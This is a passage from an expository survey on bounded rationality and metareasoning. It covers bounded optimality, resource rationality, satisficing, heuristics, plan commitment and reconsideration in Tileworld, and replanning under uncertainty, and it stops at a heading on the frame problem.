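- Calculative rationality means eventually producing the action that would have been right when the agent began to think. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move.
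- Metalevel rationality means choosing, for each decision, the best combination of computations and resulting action, with the cost of those computations included. It is one reading of Good's type II rationality.
- Bounded optimality means running the best program that the agent's machine can run in its environment.

Metalevel rationality is close to the recommendation in the project example, but it does not account for the time spent choosing which computations to run. A metalevel-rational chess program would examine exactly the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find before it must move. Working out which lines those are also takes time, and may take longer than analysing the position.

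Russell and Subramanian avoided this problem by optimising over whole programs. Any reasoning that a program does about its own reasoning then runs on the same machine and the same clock as everything else. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments the agent may face, each with its probability. V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments.

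At least one such program must exist, because a machine can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^67,108,864 programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score at tournament chess. A perfectly rational program may not exist, because the ideal player's behaviour may be something that no program on the machine can produce in time.

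The best program depends on both the deadline and the machine. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent with three decision procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent has exactly eight seconds, it should run the seven-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, that procedure finishes in time only 30 percent of the time and averages 0.21, while the five-second procedure averages 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the slower procedure is better again, averaging 0.455 compared with 0.375.

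When the deadline is uncertain, an agent can also benefit from running several procedures in order of increasing quality, so that it always has an answer ready. Russell and Subramanian tested this in a simulated mail sorter, which had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. At the best arrival rate, an optimal sequence of neural networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

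### Choosing what to think about is hard too

To optimise its use of thought, an agent has to search through possible computations, and these multiply combinatorially just as possible actions do. In 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that several basic versions of this task are intractable in the worst case.

One of their examples is a newspaper company that has to plan delivery routes in three cities before morning. It knows exactly how much money each extra hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours available, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city. So the company can't decide how to use even the first hour without considering the whole schedule.

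This problem is NP-complete because the knapsack problem is a special case of it. As with the knapsack problem, the company could find a good schedule by filling in a table. If each extra minute always saved less than the one before, the company could give the next minute to whichever city would gain most. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often break this pattern. Many have a set-up phase that produces nothing, and some stop improving for a while, then improve again when they switch to another method.

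Uncertainty about what thinking will reveal makes the problem harder, because the ideal use of thought is then a contingent plan, in which each result determines what to think about next. In another of their examples, a robot may dig for gold at one site, silver at a second or copper at a third, and has time for only two tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should then test for gold, the only better option. If it finds none, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold.

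Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing even the first test is NP-hard when the agent can test each option only once and every test has just two possible results. If the tests give information about the state of the world in general, and the agent can choose freely among them, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as classical planning.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) studies agents that must plan while their surroundings change, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step the agent either follows its current plan or pauses to improve it. Lin found that deciding optimally when to pause is at most polynomially harder than running the agent's planning program to completion. But the agent faces this decision only because it lacks the time to run that program to completion, so the result doesn't show that it can decide optimally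 in time. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance what every step of its own planning will produce.

In these settings a perfect metareasoner may do worse than an agent that doesn't metareason. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), this is likely whenever the underlying reasoner is already good, because both agents reach the same answer but the metareasoner uses more computation to reach it. A modest amount of metareasoning can still do better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

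### Looking one step ahead

The usual shortcut, which Russell and Wefald used, is to estimate the value of each available computation as though the agent would have to act immediately afterwards. The agent performs the best computation if its estimated value outweighs the time it would take, and then estimates again. It never has to consider whole sequences of computations.

The one-step method often makes an agent stop thinking too early, because it may take several computations to change which action the agent chooses. It never makes the agent think for too long. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever an agent using the method would keep thinking, an ideal agent would too. If a computation is worth doing even when the agent must act immediately afterwards, the option to keep thinking can only add to its value.

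To see how, suppose that project B in the example is instead worth 16 if two independent conditions both hold, each with an even chance, and nothing otherwise. The agent can check one condition at a time. Learning that one condition holds raises B's expected value from 4 to 8, still less than the 10 that A offers. Neither check can change the decision alone, so the one-step method gives each a value of zero, even before any deduction for the effort of checking, and the agent never starts. Yet an agent prepared to make both checks would find B worth taking a quarter of the time and would expect 11.5 before that deduction. It would need the second check only if the first went well, so investigating is worthwhile if each check takes less than 1 off the payoff.

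Tuisov notes that the same failure occurs in search programs, where examining a position may be useful only because it lets the program examine later ones. Hay and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to consider any number of further computations about a single option while ignoring the others. This would work for project B, since both checks concern the same project, but it wouldn't help where the agent has to learn about two options together before either can overtake the favourite.

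Even so, rough estimates of this kind have worked well in practice. Go programs of the time chose which moves to simulate by a rule designed for gamblers at slot machines. A gambler should avoid a bad machine because playing it loses money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues replaced the rule with estimates of the value of computation and got better play. Lin also found that one-step estimates did well in several artificial planning problems, especially where thinking at the right moments could help a lot.

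Some problems have structure that makes better methods possible. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds and incurs a penalty for each step of planning. They proved that an ideal agent plans only if doing so will change its next choice, and stops as soon as the choice changes. This let them rule out most possible sequences of planning steps. The theorem depends on planning steps having predictable results, as they do in this model. By contrast, an hour spent studying project B can be worthwhile even though the agent still chooses A half the time.

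### Programs that need only a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian could find the exactly optimal program only for very simple agents. For more complex ones they proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it on machine M if there is some constant k such that, for every other program l′ and every environment above a certain complexity n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E)

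V\* is the program's worst result across environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast. The program therefore needs only a faster machine to match any rival. Complexity theory similarly ignores constant factors.

Their main result under this standard concerns agents that don't know how much time they will have. The designer takes a good program for each of a series of fixed deadlines, each twice as long as the last, and the agent runs the programs in order. If the real deadline is t, the first program with a deadline of at least t has a deadline of less than 2t, and running the series through that program takes less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the agent therefore finishes in time with an answer at least as good. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the required speedup is four multiplied by their constant factors.

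A factor of four is small, worth less than half a move of lookahead to a chess program that examines every line of play. The theorem also gives satisficing a place in a theory of optimal thinking, because when the loss from delay is known and no signal announces the deadline, the combined program stops once its answer reaches a set standard. But the designer has to supply both that standard and a good program for each fixed deadline, and the theorem doesn't show how to find them.

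### Resource rationality

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths turned bounded optimality into a theory of the human mind, which they call resource rationality. In Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, the best heuristic for a brain B in a given environment is, in simplified notation,

h\* = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] ), over all heuristics h in H_B

H_B is the set of heuristics the brain can carry out. The cost is an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental resources.

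A researcher who uses this method starts with a problem that the mind has to solve, then assumes a class of procedures the brain might use and the resources each would use. The researcher works out which procedure best balances solving the problem well against using few resources, and compares that prediction with people's behaviour. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again, unless the assumptions are already realistic enough.

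Lieder applied the method to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just seen. In an invented example, someone starts 32 units too high, and each adjustment halves the error. Each unit of error loses 1 point, and each adjustment takes 3 points of effort. The first three adjustments gain 16, 8 and 4 points. A fourth would gain only 2, so the person should stop while still 4 units too high. The remaining bias results from using time well. In Lieder's full model the adjustments are random, but the trade-off between error and effort is the same.

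A similar argument covers people's tendency to overestimate how often extreme events happen. An agent with time to imagine only a few outcomes should imagine each one in proportion to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is its probability, u(o) its utility and ū the average utility of past experience. A disaster with a 1 percent chance that is 99 times as far from the average as the ordinary outcome deserves as much attention as the ordinary outcome. The agent can then correct for the extra attention, though imperfectly if it has imagined only a few cases. A later section examines how closely people follow such predictions.

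### A price for departing from a default

Lieder's formula requires an estimate of what each mental procedure costs, and researchers seldom know this. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, proposed a more abstract measure. Their agent begins with a default policy p₀, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without further thought. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p, and the agent pays for the size of the change. It chooses p to maximise

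Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β makes thinking cheaper. The best policy is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x))

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes, worth 10 and 13, and its default is to pick each with equal probability. At β = 0 it keeps to the default. It takes the better route about 57 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and about 95 percent at β = 1. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If the default instead favours the worse route nine times out of ten, the agent with β = 1 takes the better one only 69 percent of the time.

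*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) points out that an agent can follow this policy without evaluating every option. One way is to draw an option from the default, keep it with a probability that depends on its utility, and otherwise draw again. At β = 1, the agent would always keep the better route if it draws it, and keep the worse one about 5 percent of the time.

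The formula's main weakness comes from its generality. It measures effort by how far the choice moves from the default, which may have little to do with the work needed to find the right choice. For example, thirty projects allow about a billion possible selections, and settling on one counts as 30 bits if the default makes them all equally likely. The figure is the same whether the projects are independent, which makes the choice easy, or interact, which can make it intractable. The formula is therefore better suited to describing the effects of limited thought than to measuring how much thought a hard plan needs.

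### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether to think also uses resources. The agent in the project example could spend a few minutes working out whether the hour of study is worthwhile, but those minutes might not be worthwhile either, and checking that would take more time. Every attempt to optimise seems to require an earlier one. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, complained that economists' models lean towards Hamlet's view of people as "infinite in faculties". Adding the resources used by thinking to such a model does not obviously make it more realistic, because the person in the model now has a harder problem to solve. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, discussed this regress as part of a broader challenge to the assumption that whoever optimises is rational.

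In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) answered the charge that the theory is inconsistent by continuing the regress of decisions about how to decide beyond every finite level. His model contains all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way of refining its own perceptions. The agent must choose what it perceives as best, because the model already includes any further thinking it might do. A theorist can therefore consistently describe a limited agent as optimising, but the model doesn't give the agent a procedure, since an agent with limited time can't work through an infinite hierarchy.

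Real agents end the regress by doing something at some level without first working out whether it is best. The agents in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) sample options at random and stop when their resources run out, so they never have to decide when to stop. Under bounded optimality, the optimising is done by the designer, who has more time for it than the agent does. If a mail sorter handles a million letters, a hundred hours of design work is only about a third of a second per letter. But the designer's time is limited too, and Russell and Subramanian expected exact bounded optimality to be hard to achieve once the range of possible programs grows. Evolution and learning may not do any better, because an intractable search stays intractable when it is spread over generations.

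The philosopher Thomas Icard rejects the assumption that the agent has to do any optimising. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, scores a program π by

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U is how well the program performs and C is what it costs to run. For Icard this is an outsider's standard of assessment. The agent need not know the formula or try to maximise it, and sometimes the formula implies that the agent shouldn't deliberate at all. A firefighter who acts on trained habit can score very well without calculating anything. The standard also comes in degrees, so an observer can use it to compare two programs when nobody can find the best one.

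This removes the regress from the definition of rationality but gives a deliberating agent less guidance. Icard suggests that the view can help people decide which habits of mind to cultivate. The problem remains for psychologists who want to explain how people actually think, because they need some reason to expect human procedures to be near the optimum. Icard accepts that the difficulty of finding the optimum counts against that expectation. Godara and Alemán leave open whether evolution, childhood development or the agent itself does the optimising.

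### Whether anything could be called optimal

Critics also object that a theorist who is free to choose the constraints can make almost any behaviour optimal. If someone takes project A without studying B, the theorist can infer that they value the hour at more than 3, and if they do study B, that they value it at less. With the information-theoretic version, the theorist can even explain why someone takes B without studying it. The theorist sets the default policy to whatever the person does, puts a large enough penalty on thought, and concludes that the person was right not to depart from the default.

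Icard replies that a theorist may measure the resources a program uses in seconds or in energy, and may not know what a second is worth, but must convert those resources into value at the same rate for every program. A fixed rate rules out many patterns of behaviour. If someone spends an hour on study that would gain 3 but refuses an equally demanding hour that would gain 5, no single rate makes both choices optimal. Researchers often estimate the rate from the same behaviour that they want to explain, which weakens the restriction.

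The objection is weaker when the constraints can be measured independently. Russell and Subramanian specify the machine, its speed and the timing of the letters before they look for the best program, so they can't adjust the limits afterwards to excuse a bad program. We have no such specification for the brain, and a psychologist who keeps revising the assumed limits after each failed prediction may eventually be able to fit any result.

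A better test is whether a model predicts something new after the penalties it assigns to thinking have been fixed. Lieder's model of anchoring predicted that the bias should grow when the penalty for taking time is larger and shrink when the penalty for errors is larger, and two experiments confirmed this. People can also fall short of the standard. Lieder and colleagues estimated that people's choices in one set of gambling tasks were at most 88 percent as resource-rational as they could have been, though that figure depends on the penalties the researchers assumed for looking up and processing each payoff.

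## The view that bounded agents should rely on commitments and simple rules

An agent that checks whether each piece of thinking is worth the computation has to estimate what the thinking would yield, and those estimates take computation too. Some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists think agents should skip most of this calculation. They propose that an agent stop looking once it finds a good enough option, follow simple rules that suit its surroundings, and stick to its plans unless something important changes.

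### Stopping at good enough

Simon formed the word "satisfice" from "satisfy" and "suffice", as Schut and Wooldridge note in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (2002). A satisficing agent takes the first option that meets its standard, so it never needs a complete list of options.

The house seller in Simon's 1955 paper lowered the acceptable price as the last day approached. If an agent has no deadline and pays a fixed price for each look, its best standard stays the same throughout. Suppose that each offer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that each look costs c. An agent that already has an offer of s gains from another look only if the new offer is higher. This happens with probability 1 − s, and the average improvement is then (1 − s)/2. The best standard is the one at which the expected gain just equals the cost:

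(1 − s)²/2 = c, so s = 1 − √(2c)

At c = 0.02 the agent should accept any offer above 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so the agent sees five offers on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The accepted offer averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs. An agent that decides in advance how many offers to see and takes the best of them can expect at most 0.74 after costs, because it incurs the cost of seeing every offer even when the first is excellent.

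Small errors in the standard do little harm. A standard of 0.7 yields 0.78 after the deduction for searching, and 0.9 yields 0.75. A standard of 0.95 does more harm, because the agent needs twenty looks on average and ends up with 0.575, not much better than the 0.48 it would get by taking the first offer it sees.

Working out this standard requires knowing the odds and the penalty for each look, so the rule could be seen as a form of optimisation. Simon's own version requires less knowledge. The agent raises its standard when good options turn up easily and lowers it when they don't. In this example, an agent that starts at 0.95 and lowers its standard by 0.05 after each rejection gets about 0.76 on average, without knowing the odds or the penalty. It also copes better with unexpectedly poor offers. If no offer were ever higher than 0.5, an agent with a fixed standard of 0.8 would search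 forever, while the flexible agent would be ready to accept something after ten rejections. It still needs a rough idea of the scale of the offers to know to start near 1.

Satisficing is still subject to the hardness results. For example, deciding whether some selection of tasks fits into ten hours and earns at least 90 points is the yes-or-no form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. A standard saves work only when enough options meet it and the agent can find them. If one option in a million were good enough, an agent searching at random would have to examine a million options on average to find one.

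### Simple rules that fit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed Simon's idea that simple mechanisms can do well in the right environment. In *Why Heuristics Work* (2008), he describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, and distinguishes the study of what the toolbox contains from the study of where each heuristic succeeds or fails. He calls a heuristic "ecologically rational" if it fits its environment. For example, expecting the more famous of two tennis players to win is a good rule if players become famous by winning rather than through advertising.

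Many of these heuristics are fast-and-frugal trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, where any answer can end the series. In a well-known medical example, doctors use one to sort heart-attack patients by risk. If a patient's systolic blood pressure is 91 or below, the patient is at high risk and the doctor asks nothing more. Otherwise, a patient of 62 or younger is at low risk. For an older patient, the risk level depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast.

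A simple rule that ignores most of the available information can still be more accurate than a method that weighs all of it. When someone has to learn from a small number of cases, a complicated formula tends to fit chance features of those cases along with the real pattern. A simple rule has fewer parts that can be wrong. Gigerenzer therefore thinks heuristics can be the better choice even for people who have time to calculate.

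An agent that relies on simple rules still needs the right rules and has to apply each in the right situation. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues argue in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018) that the intractable problem has only moved from making decisions to meeting these requirements. Gigerenzer's school had criticised theories of ideal rationality for requiring a mind with demonic powers of computation. In Otworowska and colleagues' view, the school's own toolbox theory requires the same powers of whatever process fits the rules to the environment, whether evolution, development or learning.

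Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, extend the proof. Their toolbox is a set of fast-and-frugal trees plus another such tree that selects which one to use. They score a toolbox by the share of situations in which it chooses a satisfactory action. If P differs from NP, then for any required score above zero, no efficient method can always find a toolbox of limited size that reaches it. The problem stays hard when there are only two possible actions, and when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist.

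Rich and colleagues show that adapting a toolbox to gradual change is also hard, even though a species or a learner usually starts with one that already works. Suppose there were a fast way to repair a toolbox after a single change in the environment. Then one could start with an almost empty environment, add the full environment's events, actions and situations one by one, and repair the toolbox each time. This would produce a toolbox for the full environment with a modest amount of total work, but that problem is already known to be hard.

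These are worst-case results, and evolution only had to cope with the environments our ancestors lived in. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, found restrictions on the environment under which people could have acquired such a toolbox, provided that adaptation exploited them. Rich and colleagues likewise conclude that the toolbox theory is incomplete rather than false. Its defenders need to explain which features of real environments make good rules easy to find.

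The objection does not favour those who want agents to optimise their thinking. In a later paper, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) point out that resource rationality, like the toolbox, tries to keep thought tractable by shifting part of the work elsewhere.

### Plans that limit later thought

The philosopher Michael Bratman was more interested in how one decision can save an agent from making others than in simple rules for deciding. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, he argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because someone who intends to do something treats the question of whether to do it as settled.

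In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design for artificial agents in which existing plans limit what the agent has to consider. For example, a person who has decided to attend a meeting no longer weighs attending against other uses of the hour. They work out how to get there in time, rule out anything that would make them miss it, and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that they will be there.

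A commitment can greatly reduce the number of options an agent has to consider. If an organisation with thirty candidate projects commits to one that clashes with ten others, nineteen remain open, and the number of possible selections falls from over a billion to 524,288. If the commitment was a mistake, the best selection may be among those the organisation no longer considers.

Plans should be partial, because details about the distant future are often not worth working out. Someone may decide to buy a book on the way home without deciding which route to take or how to pay. Leaving such details open also avoids needless conflicts between plans. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves the payment method open. The agent fills in the missing steps later, but must do so before the plan becomes impossible without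 them.

In the 1988 design, one part of the program generates new options by searching for ways to complete existing plans, and another does so by detecting unexpected opportunities and threats. A filter then removes options that are incompatible with the agent's plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a program can do quickly. Bratman and colleagues accept that a crude filter will let some incompatible options through and block some compatible ones.

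An agent that never reconsidered its plans would fail to respond to emergencies such as a fire. Simon's 1967 paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* addresses this problem by asking how a mind that works on one thing at a time can serve many needs. In his account, the agent drops a goal when it has reached it, come close enough, run out of time for it, or tried its methods without success. A separate mechanism interrupts current work when something urgent comes up, such as a loud noise, hunger or an alarming memory. Simon thought that much of what we call emotion serves to interrupt us in this way. The mechanism works only if some simple monitoring runs constantly alongside the agent's other work.

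Bratman and colleagues give their agent a similar mechanism, which they call a filter override. Under certain conditions, it makes the agent reconsider a plan even though the new option is incompatible with it. The agent then compares the old plan with the new option, since the override itself doesn't choose the new one.

Their example is a robot, Rosie, which sets out to repair a computer display and brings a replacement picture tube. On arrival, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is clearly worthwhile, because adjusting the contrast is far easier than fitting a new tube. In another version of the story, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie compares repair with replacement at length and finds repair slightly better, but the improvement is too small to justify the time spent. In a third version, Rosie notices a slightly better kind of spare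 tube in the room and ignores it. This may be the right policy, even though Rosie ends up using the worse tube, if comparing the two would have kept the robot from other work.

No setting of the override avoids every such mistake. Rosie can miss fewer improvements only by reconsidering more readily, which wastes more time on comparisons that change nothing. Triggering the override exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change would require having the result already, which would make the deliberation unnecessary. A designer can only look for a setting that works well on balance. If tubes are expensive, for example, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to fitting a new one.

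### How often to reconsider

In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette presented a simulated world they had built to test such settings. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy for controlling deliberation to depend largely on the environment.

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani reviews this work and describes how their agent chose between holes. When it deliberated fully, it could divide a hole's score by the effort involved, measured as the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needed. The override used a test that took much less computation, and triggered new deliberation if the new hole's score exceeded the current one's by more than a set margin.

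In an example with invented figures, the agent is heading for a 30-point hole five steps away, with a tile five steps from the hole. The hole's value is 30/(5 + 10) = 2. A 50-point hole then appears fifteen steps away, with its nearest tile ten steps from it, so its value is 50/(15 + 20), or about 1.4. If the margin is 10, the agent stops to deliberate and then keeps its original plan. A margin of 25 would have avoided this deliberation, but it would also make the agent ignore a 50-point hole right beside it.

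In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version of this world and had their agents reconsider at fixed intervals. One agent reconsidered only after finishing what it was doing, another at every clock tick, and a third every few ticks. The first did best when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time on deliberation, while the second did best when the world changed very fast.

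A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A hole is always ten steps away, and checking whether it is still there takes a fifth as long as a step. When the agent finds that the hole has vanished, it sets off for another. An agent that never checks finds out only on arrival. The table gives the number of holes filled in the time needed to walk a hundred steps.

| Chance that the hole vanishes during each step | Never checks | Checks at every step | Notices at no cost |
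|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 20 percent | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The last column supports Cariani's main criticism of reconsidering at fixed intervals. A change in circumstances should prompt an agent to think again, and the passing of time is a poor substitute. In this model, an agent that gets a signal when its hole vanishes, without using any resources to detect it, never does worse than the other two agents, however fast the world changes.

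Outside games with visible scores, it is harder to say what should signal an agent to reconsider. The agent could reconsider when some alternative is much more desirable overall, but Cariani objects that judging overall desirability is most of deliberation, so this override would take almost as much computation as the deliberation it was supposed to replace.

Cariani has a different objection to treating reconsideration as a form of metareasoning. In one such model, by Schut and colleagues, the agent divides the average distance to a point on the board by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders if the result is smaller than the distance to its current hole. Suppose the average distance is twelve and the agent is four steps from its hole. If two new holes have appeared, the result is six and the agent carries on, but if four have appeared, the result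 is three and it reconsiders. Cariani doubts that these figures are good estimates of what deliberation is worth, because they leave out how valuable the new holes are and where they appeared. He sees the rule as a simple response to conspicuous features of the environment.

He proposes making that explicit with a rule that an agent should reconsider a plan whenever some incompatible option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can judge with almost no effort. Suppose someone with tickets for a Broadway musical learns that a favourite musician will be playing near home on the same night. They know at once that they love this musician's concerts, before they have thought about refunds or hotels, and that is reason enough to reconsider. The rule is general and takes little computation, but it shares a weakness with the comparison of scores in Tileworld. A single attractive feature will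 sometimes set off pointless deliberation, and a plan can also go wrong without any obvious sign.

The case for filters depends on deliberation requiring a lot of computation. Pollack and Ringuette acknowledged that if deliberation is very simple, a separate filter may be redundant, since the agent can decide afresh each time. Cariani thinks filters may be redundant for tightly constrained tasks but not for open-ended ones, such as finishing a half-written script or choosing when to change the subject of a conversation.

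### Improving a master plan

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock criticizes the goal of finding the best plan. He first argues that an agent cannot choose its actions one at a time. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Taking both in one trip may be better than taking only the gold or only the silver, even though the load might damage the springs. But making two trips may be better still. Taking the gold alone is then sensible only because it is part of a plan that also includes the silver.

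Pollock argues that comparing whole plans by expected value and choosing the best fails for an agent with many unrelated goals, which has to make small plans for each goal as it comes up. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivering it to the first is worth 10 and to the second 8. The first plan seems better. But adding a battery recharge worth 5 to the second plan makes a plan worth 13, which still competes with the first plan and now beats it. Adding the recharge to the first plan as well raises its value to 15 and restores its lead, until another errand is added to the second. Almost every small plan competes with some larger plan that is worth more, so a rule that allows only plans with no better competitor would allow hardly any.

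Pollock argues that a realistic agent, such as a rover on an unfamiliar planet, can't plan by comparing only complete plans for everything it will ever do, because it could never search through them. Its knowledge and goals also keep changing. If the rover discovers that sand of a certain colour is treacherous, routes that looked fine before are no longer acceptable, and it can't redo all its earlier planning each time it learns something.

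Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, proposes that the agent keep a single master plan made up of all the plans it has adopted. It judges a new plan by how much adding it would increase the master plan's value. If the robot's commitments are worth 40 together, and would be worth 46 with an extra delivery, the delivery contributes 6. A delivery worth 10 in isolation might contribute nothing if it left the battery too low for the next job. The agent can act on the master plan at any time and keep improving it for as long as the agent exists.

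This gives Bratman's commitments a way to change, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. The agent in the earlier knapsack example had filled six of its ten hours with a task worth 66 points. It can't add either of the five-hour tasks, and swapping its task for one of them would lower the plan's value. It will find the plan worth 100 only if it considers dropping its task and adding both of the others in a single change. An agent that considers more changes together gets stuck this way less often, but it also comes closer to the search that Pollock wanted to avoid.

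A defender of optimisation can also accept much of this and recommend choosing the best of the options that come to mind. An agent that did so might behave very much like Pollock's. The two views differ over what counts as a failure. For Pollock, an agent is not irrational for missing a better master plan, as long as it remains ready to adopt one.

### Which contingencies to plan for

A commitment has to survive events the agent can't predict. As shown earlier, a contingent plan for ten steps with two outcomes each has 1,023 decision points. An agent can avoid nearly all of them by planning only for the outcomes it expects and replanning when something else happens. It then makes at most ten plans over the ten steps.

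This method did surprisingly well in the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004. Most of the entrants used methods designed for Markov decision processes. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) report in *FF-Replan* that the winning program discarded the probabilities. It replaced each uncertain action with one that always had its most likely result, gave the simplified problem to a fast classical planner called FF, and followed the plan until something unexpected happened. Then it planned again from the new situation.

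A later, more optimistic version treated every possible outcome as something the agent could choose, as if a gambler could decide to roll a six. Yoon and colleagues tested it on the problems of the 2006 competition, which covered nine kinds of task. It beat the official winner overall, came first on five kinds of task and never ranked below second.

Replanning worked best where accidents did little harm. In one set of problems, a robot stacks blocks and sometimes drops one. The robot can pick the block up again, so it doesn't need to plan for drops in advance. Ignoring such accidents saved enough time for the replanning program to handle problems that were too large for competing programs that planned more carefully.

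It did badly on problems where an accident could make the goal unreachable. Some of the 2004 problems involved blocks that might explode or tyres that might go flat, and both versions failed most of their attempts at them. More careful planning would not necessarily have worked. On the exploding blocks, the optimistic version succeeded occasionally, while every other planner in the comparison failed every time, including those that reasoned about probabilities. Yoon and colleagues also found that the 2006 problems with explosions were easier than those of 2004, because the explosions mattered less, and that their program had been lucky on some of the tyre problems. Competition results like these depend heavily on who sets the problems.

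In 2007, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux worked out when an agent loses something that matters by ignoring probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their paper as requiring three conditions. There must be more than one way to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which way it goes. There must also be a dead end, a situation from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, and some choices must make that dead end more likely than others do, even though all of them might succeed.

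Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to get the ladder put back, while climbing down carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. A program that assumes the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it because it takes fewer steps. The optimistic program makes the same choice, and neither can replan after a fatal fall.

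A partial remedy is to keep the optimistic method but give each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so that unlikely outcomes are penalised more. Calling for help then has a penalty of zero and climbing has a penalty of about 0.5, so the program calls for help. But it still rates an action only by its single most likely path to the goal. Suppose that one route has a 50 percent chance of success along a single path, that another can succeed along three separate paths with a 30 percent chance each, and that every failure is fatal. The program takes the first route, although the second succeeds 90 percent of the time.

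For an agent with limited time, this suggests preparing for the events that it couldn't recover from later and leaving the rest until they happen. Preparation pays if

p × (loss if unprepared − loss if prepared) > cost of preparing

Suppose that a driver has a 5 percent chance of a flat tyre, that carrying a spare means a loss of 1 unit, and that a flat is harmless with a spare. In a town, a flat without a spare might mean a loss of 10. The expected loss is then 0.5, so the driver can leave the spare at home. In a desert, the loss might be 1,000, and the expected loss is 50. The flat is equally likely in both places, but the driver can do less about it afterwards in the desert.

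A planner can also use satisficing to decide how much to prepare. It makes a simple plan, simulates it many times, and notes any situations the plan doesn't cover. It then adds branches for them until the chance of reaching an uncovered situation is below a set threshold. This keeps the plan small, but a rare disaster may fall below the threshold, so the planner has to handle dead ends separately.

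Recognising a dead end can be as hard as planning. To show that a situation is hopeless, the agent has to show that no sequence of actions, even with lucky outcomes, leads from it to the goal. Bylander proved this problem PSPACE-complete. A policy that takes less computation is to think longer before any action the agent doesn't know how to undo. This wastes some time on actions that turn out to be harmless, and it doesn't help when waiting is also irreversible, as when an offer is about to expire or a storm is coming.

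## The view that deciding what is relevant is the deeper obstacle

Every method of choice covered so far starts from a description of the situation. An agent that optimises needs a list of options, and one that follows simple rules needs to know which questions to ask. The driver who weighs the price of a spare tyre against the risk of a flat already knows that a tyre could go flat. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists believe that forming this description is the hardest part. In their view, an agent must decide what counts as an option, a consequence or a goal before it can search, and more computing power doesn't solve that problem.

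### The frame problem

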